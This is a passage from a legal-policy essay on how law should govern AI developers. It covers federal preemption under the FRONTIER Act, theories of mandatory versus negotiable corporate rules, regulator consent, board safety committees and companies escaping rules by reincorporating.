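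Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the state laws. The word "new" might leave existing duties in place. In return, the bill would let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

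In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective if, say, a state required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the proposal's chances there.

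The bill's three areas do not include corporate structure, and the bill would preserve state laws that apply to businesses generally. Delaware could therefore probably still change its rules on who elects directors and how a company amends its charter, even if the bill became law.

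## Which protections should be mandatory, and which can be negotiated?

The new state and European laws leave boards and charters to corporate law. A legislature that wanted to go further would have to decide which protections every developer must have, which a company may drop only with an outsider's permission, and which founders and investors can negotiate freely.

### Grounds for a mandatory rule

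In their 1989 article on penalty defaults, Ayres and Gertner gave two reasons to stop people from contracting out of a rule. The rule may protect people outside the contract or the people who sign it. Zamir and Ayres start from the same distinction in *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* (2020) and ask when lighter measures would be enough.

A cartel is a standard example of an agreement that harms outsiders. Its members understand the deal and all gain from it, while their customers pay higher prices, so giving the members more information would not prevent the harm. Zamir and Ayres point out that hardly anyone objects in principle to mandatory rules that prevent such harm. Liberals accept that freedom of contract does not include freedom to harm others, and economists accept that the harm may exceed the parties' gains.

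Mandatory rules that protect the signatories are more controversial. Zamir and Ayres cite a study of tens of thousands of households in which fewer than 0.2 percent of people shopping for software opened the contract. Sellers have little reason to offer good terms when so few buyers read them. A legislature can first try requiring disclosure or a cooling-off period, and forbid a harmful term if those fail. Katz (2026), in *Mandatory Rules*, also finds grounds for mandatory rules in contracts between businesses, for example where one side has far more power or information.

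Some rules protect both the people who sign a contract and people outside it. A 2016 federal statute bars businesses from using contracts to prevent customer reviews, which helps reviewers and their readers. Similarly, a ban on silencing an AI company's staff helps employees, who may have agreed to stay silent to keep shares worth millions, and the people an unsafe model could hurt.

Jeffrey Gordon's *The Mandatory Structure of Corporate Law* (1989) adds opportunistic amendment as a third ground for mandatory rules. Founders who put bad terms in the first charter get less for their shares. Once investors have paid, that discipline is gone, and managers choose when to propose a change and what to attach to it. Suppose they combine a merger that brings shareholders $60 million with an amendment that costs them $50 million. Shareholders will approve the package, although they would have done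 better with the merger alone. Someone with $10,000 of stock in a $10 billion company loses only $50 from the amendment, so few shareholders will study it.

Safety commitments raise the same problem for a wider group. A researcher may take a job, or a donor may give money, because of a commitment that the company later amends, and either may lack a vote on the change. Gordon's argument supports limits on later changes better than limits on what founders may choose at the start.

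### The contractual case for freedom

Easterbrook and Fischel, whose contractual theory relies on investors to punish bad terms, thought legislatures should mostly avoid making rules mandatory. A rule that suits most companies will be wrong for some, and if no company may depart from it, nobody will discover a better one.

*The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) argues that corporate governance is the wrong tool for problems that harm outsiders, like pollution. If the state makes polluting expensive enough, a board that cares only about profit will pollute less. The book argues that redesigning the board to care less about profit would produce less wealth and less clean air than setting the right price on pollution. Seeing a corporation as a contract therefore does not rule out regulation, since, as Open Casebook notes, cartels are contracts too and the law makes them a crime.

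In *Deprogramming Corporations*, Pargendler (2026) describes a "modular" division of legal work. Environmental law deals with pollution, labour law with workers and financial regulation with systemic risk, which leaves corporate law free to serve shareholders alone. Pargendler considers the division a historical accident that hides how ordinary corporate rules affect everyone else. For example, when a controlling shareholder makes the company overpay for an asset the shareholder owns, minority investors lose money, but the deal also concentrates wealth and political power. Disclosure rules written for investors also help the public hold companies to account.

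For AI, the modular answer works only if other laws set the right penalties, and so far they don't. The state fines start at $1 million or less for a violation that might earn a developer hundreds of millions. Even much larger fines would fail in the worst cases. Suppose a company worth $500 billion causes $2 trillion of damage. It can pay at most a quarter of that, and limited liability means that its shareholders lose only what they invested, so they have no financial reason to consider the remaining $1.5 trillion. Moon (2026), in *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking*, notes that law professors have long proposed weakening limited liability for such reasons, but legislatures have not adopted their proposals. Rules on testing, reporting or governance could help fill this gap because they apply before the damage happens.

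Even a well-justified mandatory rule may achieve little. Bernard Black's *Is Corporate Law Trivial?* (1990) argued that many supposedly mandatory rules in state corporate law make no practical difference, because companies would follow them anyway, can easily avoid them, can get the legislature to change them, or rarely face the situations they cover. Delaware's quick reversal of the Moelis decision fits this account.

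A mandatory rule can matter even when every company already does what it requires, because a company may later want to stop. A duty to publish a safety framework, for example, could seem trivial in Black's sense, since the leading developers already had one. Similarly, a 2024 statute requiring developers to keep a promise to pause would have looked pointless at Anthropic until February 2026, when the company dropped its promise.

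### Consent from a stand-in

A legislature need not forbid a change outright. It could use an altering rule that lets a company drop a protection but makes this difficult. Let G be what founders and investors gain by dropping it, H the harm to everyone else, and C the cost of opting out. The company will opt out whenever

G > C

whereas the change is good for society as a whole only when

G > H

The two conditions match if C equals H. But special wording, a supermajority vote and a waiting period might together cost a company a few million dollars, which is too little to protect a clause that costs shareholders $1 billion. Zamir and Ayres similarly conclude that sticky defaults can reduce harm to outsiders in some cases, but that parties are more likely to opt out the further their interests are from society's.

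If anyone knew how large the harm was, the state could charge a tax equal to it. Otherwise, the state needs someone to consent on behalf of the people at risk.

| Stand-in | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Demand documents, negotiate terms and sue | Represent people in other states and countries, or judge a model's dangers without hired experts |
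| Specialist regulator | Employ its own experts, inspect models in confidence and treat all developers alike | Move faster than its budget and procedures allow, or hold out against a legislature that wants a change approved |
| Mission guardian | Spot trouble early and act within days | Protect its own powers if insiders can amend them |
| Court | Hear evidence from both sides and issue a binding order | Start a case, or design a technical safeguard |
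| Insurer | Put a price on the risk with its own money at stake | Gain anything from preventing losses above its policy limit |

Nobody on this list represents everyone who could get hurt. Suppose dropping a protection causes $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's roughly 8 billion people. California's 39 million residents would bear about $49 million of it, and Delaware's one million about $1.25 million. A company that offered California $60 million in extra tax revenue could therefore leave Californians better off while the rest of the world lost more than $9.9 billion. OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California was a benefit of this kind, though there is no evidence that Attorney General Rob Bonta gave up any safety term in exchange. A federal regulator would have a similar problem, because Americans would bear only about 4 percent of the harm.

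Real officials are not so calculating, and a danger to everyone also threatens their own voters. An imperfect representative is still better than none, as OpenAI's restructuring showed.

Requiring a regulator's consent is more practical for charter amendments than for late incident reports. A company rarely needs to amend its charter in a hurry, so it can wait two months for a regulator to study the proposal. It can't ask permission in the middle of a security breach, and a regulator that had to approve every late report would have little time for other work. The statute must also specify what happens if the regulator never replies. Treating silence as consent would turn the rule into a notice period, much like the 21 days that California gets before OpenAI changes its mission. But if silence counts as refusal, an underfunded regulator could unintentionally block a company's charter amendments.

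### A test for each protection

Four questions about any protection follow from these arguments. Who gets hurt if a company drops it? Can those people, or someone acting for them, agree to the change? Can an outsider tell whether the company is complying? Would the same rule suit every developer?

If only investors and managers stand to lose, they can negotiate the protections among themselves. If other people would lose, a mandatory rule works best when breaches are visible and the same protection suits every company. When the right protection varies by company, a default that developers can change only with an outsider's consent makes more sense. If nobody can observe compliance, a mandate will mostly produce paperwork, however great the danger.

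| Protection | Who loses without it | Can they or a stand-in consent? | Is a breach visible? | Does one form suit all? | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower rights | Staff and the public | Staff can, but under pressure; the public cannot | Yes, in the contract's wording | Yes | Mandatory |
| Incident reports | The public and other developers | Not in time | Often, once staff or victims speak up | Yes | Mandatory |
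| Accurate disclosure | Everyone who relies on it | No | Sometimes, with audits and whistleblowers | Yes | Mandatory |
| Outside audits | The public | A regulator could | Yes | Only among large developers | Mandatory for those (disputed) |
| Board safety committee | The public | A regulator could | Its existence is visible, its diligence is not | No | Default with outside consent (disputed) |
| Trust that elects directors | The public, and staff who relied on it | A regulator could | Yes, if its agreements are public | No | Free to adopt, outside consent to remove (disputed) |
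| Purpose clause | The public, a little | An attorney general could | Rarely | No | Freely negotiable (disputed) |
| Profit cap | Whoever receives the excess, and perhaps the public | The recipient can | Yes, if its terms are public | No | Freely negotiable unless a charity receives the excess (disputed) |

Whistleblower rights are the easiest case. The statute should set a minimum, a type of rule that Zamir and Ayres call a unidirectional mandate. A developer could let its staff speak to journalists as well as officials, but could not give them fewer rights than the statute does.

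A legislature must also decide how to handle forbidden clauses that companies leave in their contracts. OpenAI's exit agreements kept people quiet even though, according to Sam Altman, the company never took back anyone's equity. Employees who don't know that a clause is void will obey it, so fining companies for including it would protect them better than only making it unenforceable in court.

Incident reports lose much of their value if each developer can negotiate its own definition of an incident, because nobody could compare companies or spot a pattern. The other protections depend on accurate disclosure, since a regulator can't sensibly consent to a change if the company has misled it.

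It is harder to decide whether audits should be mandatory or negotiable, because qualified auditors are scarce and developers can choose their own. One compromise would let a regulator accept a substitute, such as tests by a government laboratory.

Trusts are the most disputed protection. Requiring one at every developer would be a mistake, given how little evidence there is that they work and how differently companies are built. But once a company has used a trust to attract staff and goodwill, Gordon's concern about later amendments applies to removing it. Fried and Reiter would object that requiring outside consent makes bad trustees even harder to remove. A statute could meet part of that objection by letting investors replace trustees who perform badly while requiring outside consent to abolish the trust. The consent requirement might also discourage founders from setting up a trust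 at all, as a strict exit vote may have discouraged companies from becoming PBCs.

Requiring a regulator's consent to change most purpose clauses would waste the regulator's time, because nearly any decision by the directors is compatible with those clauses. Advance notice to staff and customers would probably achieve as much. OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore profit on safety questions is much more specific, and deleting it could change what the board decides, so outside consent would be worth requiring there.

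Profit caps mainly divide money between investors and whoever gets the excess, and Weiss's examples suggest that caps can either encourage or discourage safety spending. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring would call leaving caps negotiable too lenient, because the public was meant to receive the excess. But charity law already gave the attorneys general a say in that restructuring, which is a reason to keep that law strong but not a reason to require caps at other companies.

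### A mandatory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, would instead make one of these protections mandatory. They want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety from universities, AI labs or other businesses.

Fan and Nguyen argue that the unusual structures have failed. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, both resigned in May 2024, after several other safety staff had left. They take this as a sign that joining a nonprofit to a business did not work. Fan and Nguyen propose a committee within an ordinary board. It would keep up with the risks with help from experts inside and outside the company, recommend a compliance framework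 to the full board, and require regular audits.

They compare it to the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. But the federal regulation they cite mostly requires companies to disclose whether they have these committees and whether the members are independent. A closer precedent is the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which required large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee with at least one experienced risk manager, wherever they were incorporated.

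The proposal gives the committee less power than its title suggests. The committee would review and recommend, whereas OpenAI's existing committee can halt a release. Shareholders could still vote its members off the board, unless the new law protected them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for firms that finance start-ups, could publish a list of candidates. Directors chosen from that list might be independent of management but keen to stay on good terms with investors.

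Finding enough safety experts is another difficulty. If 1,000 start-ups counted as AI companies, they would need experts for up to 3,000 seats, and many of the people who qualify already work for a developer or own shares in one. Fan and Nguyen concede that start-ups need nearly all their money to build their products, but don't consider the burden too heavy given the danger. Limiting the rule to, say, ten frontier developers would reduce the number of seats to 30, but finding people with the right expertise would still be hard. Anthropic's committee had two members in October, and neither was an AI researcher.

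A company can also have a committee and tell it nothing, as may have happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. A mandate would achieve more if it gave the committee its own staff and the right to hear about every serious incident within a day.

Fan and Nguyen don't make what may be the best argument for the proposal, which is that members of a board safety committee can't easily claim that safety was someone else's job. The committee's minutes also show what they knew. When shareholders sued Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the lack of a board committee responsible for aircraft safety counted against the directors. A committee is therefore a sensible default, but a developer with a good alternative, such as a stronger committee at its parent company, could ask a regulator to accept that instead.

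### Costs and ageing rules

In *Personalizing Mandatory Rules in Contract Law* (2019), Ben-Shahar and Porat call mandatory rules the most effective technique in consumer protection and the riskiest. Mandatory rules guarantee a minimum that nobody can get around, but they may raise prices or shrink the market.

With AI, the main risk is that a rule goes out of date. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first tests into a statute in 2023, developers might still be running them long after the company had revised them. A duty to test by the best available methods would stay current longer, though it would also give developers more room to argue that they had complied.

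Mandatory rules can be flexible, and Zamir and Ayres think this weakens the usual case against them. A legislature can write a broad standard instead of a precise rule, tailor a rule to particular groups, or let people depart from it under set conditions. They list ten such design choices, so someone who objects to one rigid rule has not shown that the subject should be left to negotiation.

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 1 percent of annual revenue from a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.01 percent from one that earns $50 billion. Large developers may even welcome an audit requirement because it slows their challengers. Current laws exempt developers below a revenue threshold from most duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company with few customers could build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It would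 be better to apply cheap duties, such as whistleblower protection and incident reports, to every frontier developer and reserve costly audits for those that can afford them.

Another risk is that developers will comply only in form. Zamir and Ayres report mounting evidence that disclosure duties often fail to change what consumers do. Disclosure by AI developers is more likely to work, because its main readers are regulators, journalists and rival researchers, who are paid to read it. But it will not help much if developers learn to fill their reports with generalities.

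### Moving to a laxer state

A company can escape a mandatory rule of corporate law by reincorporating. Moon shows this with the duty of directors to keep the company within the law, a duty most scholars had thought inescapable.

In Delaware, directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if doing so is profitable. Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, they must also make a good-faith effort to detect violations. A Delaware judge wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 people.

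Nevada does not let shareholders sue over failed oversight of this kind. They have to show intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, and they will struggle to find the evidence. In a private company they generally need 15 percent of the shares to inspect its records, and a listed company can refuse inspection altogether. By contrast, the shareholders who sued Boeing in Delaware had 660,000 pages of internal documents before they filed. (Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can normally demand in 2025, one of several recent changes that Pargendler regards as a loss of accountability.)

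The law in the Cayman Islands is similar. In *Winn v. Schafer*, shareholders of an insurer incorporated there alleged that its officers and directors had issued reports that broke American securities law. A New York court, applying Cayman law, rejected the claim because the alleged conduct did not amount to something like self-dealing.

This difference also affects safety statutes. A fine of $1 million will not stop a board that thinks only of profit from skipping an expensive test. But a Delaware director who knowingly approved the breach would also risk a personal lawsuit that exculpation clauses and most insurance do not cover. Moon accepts that directors seldom pay out of their own pockets, but such lawsuits damage their reputations. The risk is much smaller in Nevada, so the same fine restrains a company less there.

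States have little reason to resist this. Moon cites Lucian Bebchuk's 1992 argument that states competing for incorporations will look after managers and shareholders, who choose where to incorporate, and neglect third parties. If Delaware put an expensive safety rule into its corporate law, it would probably lose the developers it wanted to restrain.

Statutes that apply wherever a company does business are much harder to escape. If a testing rule costs a developer $300 million a year, and the developer makes $2 billion a year in profit from customers in a large state, it would lose more money by leaving the state than by complying.

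- If the rule belongs to the corporate law of the state of incorporation, the developer can hold one shareholder vote, pay perhaps $10 million in fees and taxes, and keep every customer.
- If the rule applies to anyone who sells AI services in the large state, the developer has to give up $2 billion a year to avoid spending $300 million, so it will stay and comply.

A small state where the developer makes only $100 million could not enforce the same rule, because the developer would leave. This kind of law therefore needs a big market, such as California, the European Union or the whole United States.

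Courts also treat the two kinds of rule differently. Antitrust, environmental and labour laws apply to a corporation wherever it operates, as Moon points out, but the law of the state where it is incorporated governs its internal affairs. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), an investor in a Delaware company claimed a separate class vote on a merger under a California statute that applied to companies with most of their business and shareholders in California. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim because only Delaware law determined who could vote. The court would probably rule the same way if California required Delaware companies to let a trust elect their directors.

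California could get around this by regulating model releases instead of boards. For example, a statute could forbid anyone to offer a frontier model in the state until someone independent of management has approved its safeguards. A developer could comply through a board committee, a trust or an outside body, and this flexibility suits a protection that has no single best form. But Congress may be more willing to override such a law. The FRONTIER Act could leave the states with the rules that companies find easiest to escape, because it limits new duties on developers but not general business law.

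A federal corporate law would close both exits. Moon opposes one, partly because Congress has a poor record on corporate law. He quotes Black's warning that state laws are easy to change but "won't matter much", while federal laws can matter but are hard to correct. Moon would rather have prosecutors look harder at companies incorporated in places like Nevada and treat that choice as a sign of weak internal compliance. An attorney general could do this with AI developers without new legislation. The choice of state would be only a rough signal, since companies move for other reasons too. One study Moon cites found that Nevada's lax rules made small companies with few institutional investors more valuable.
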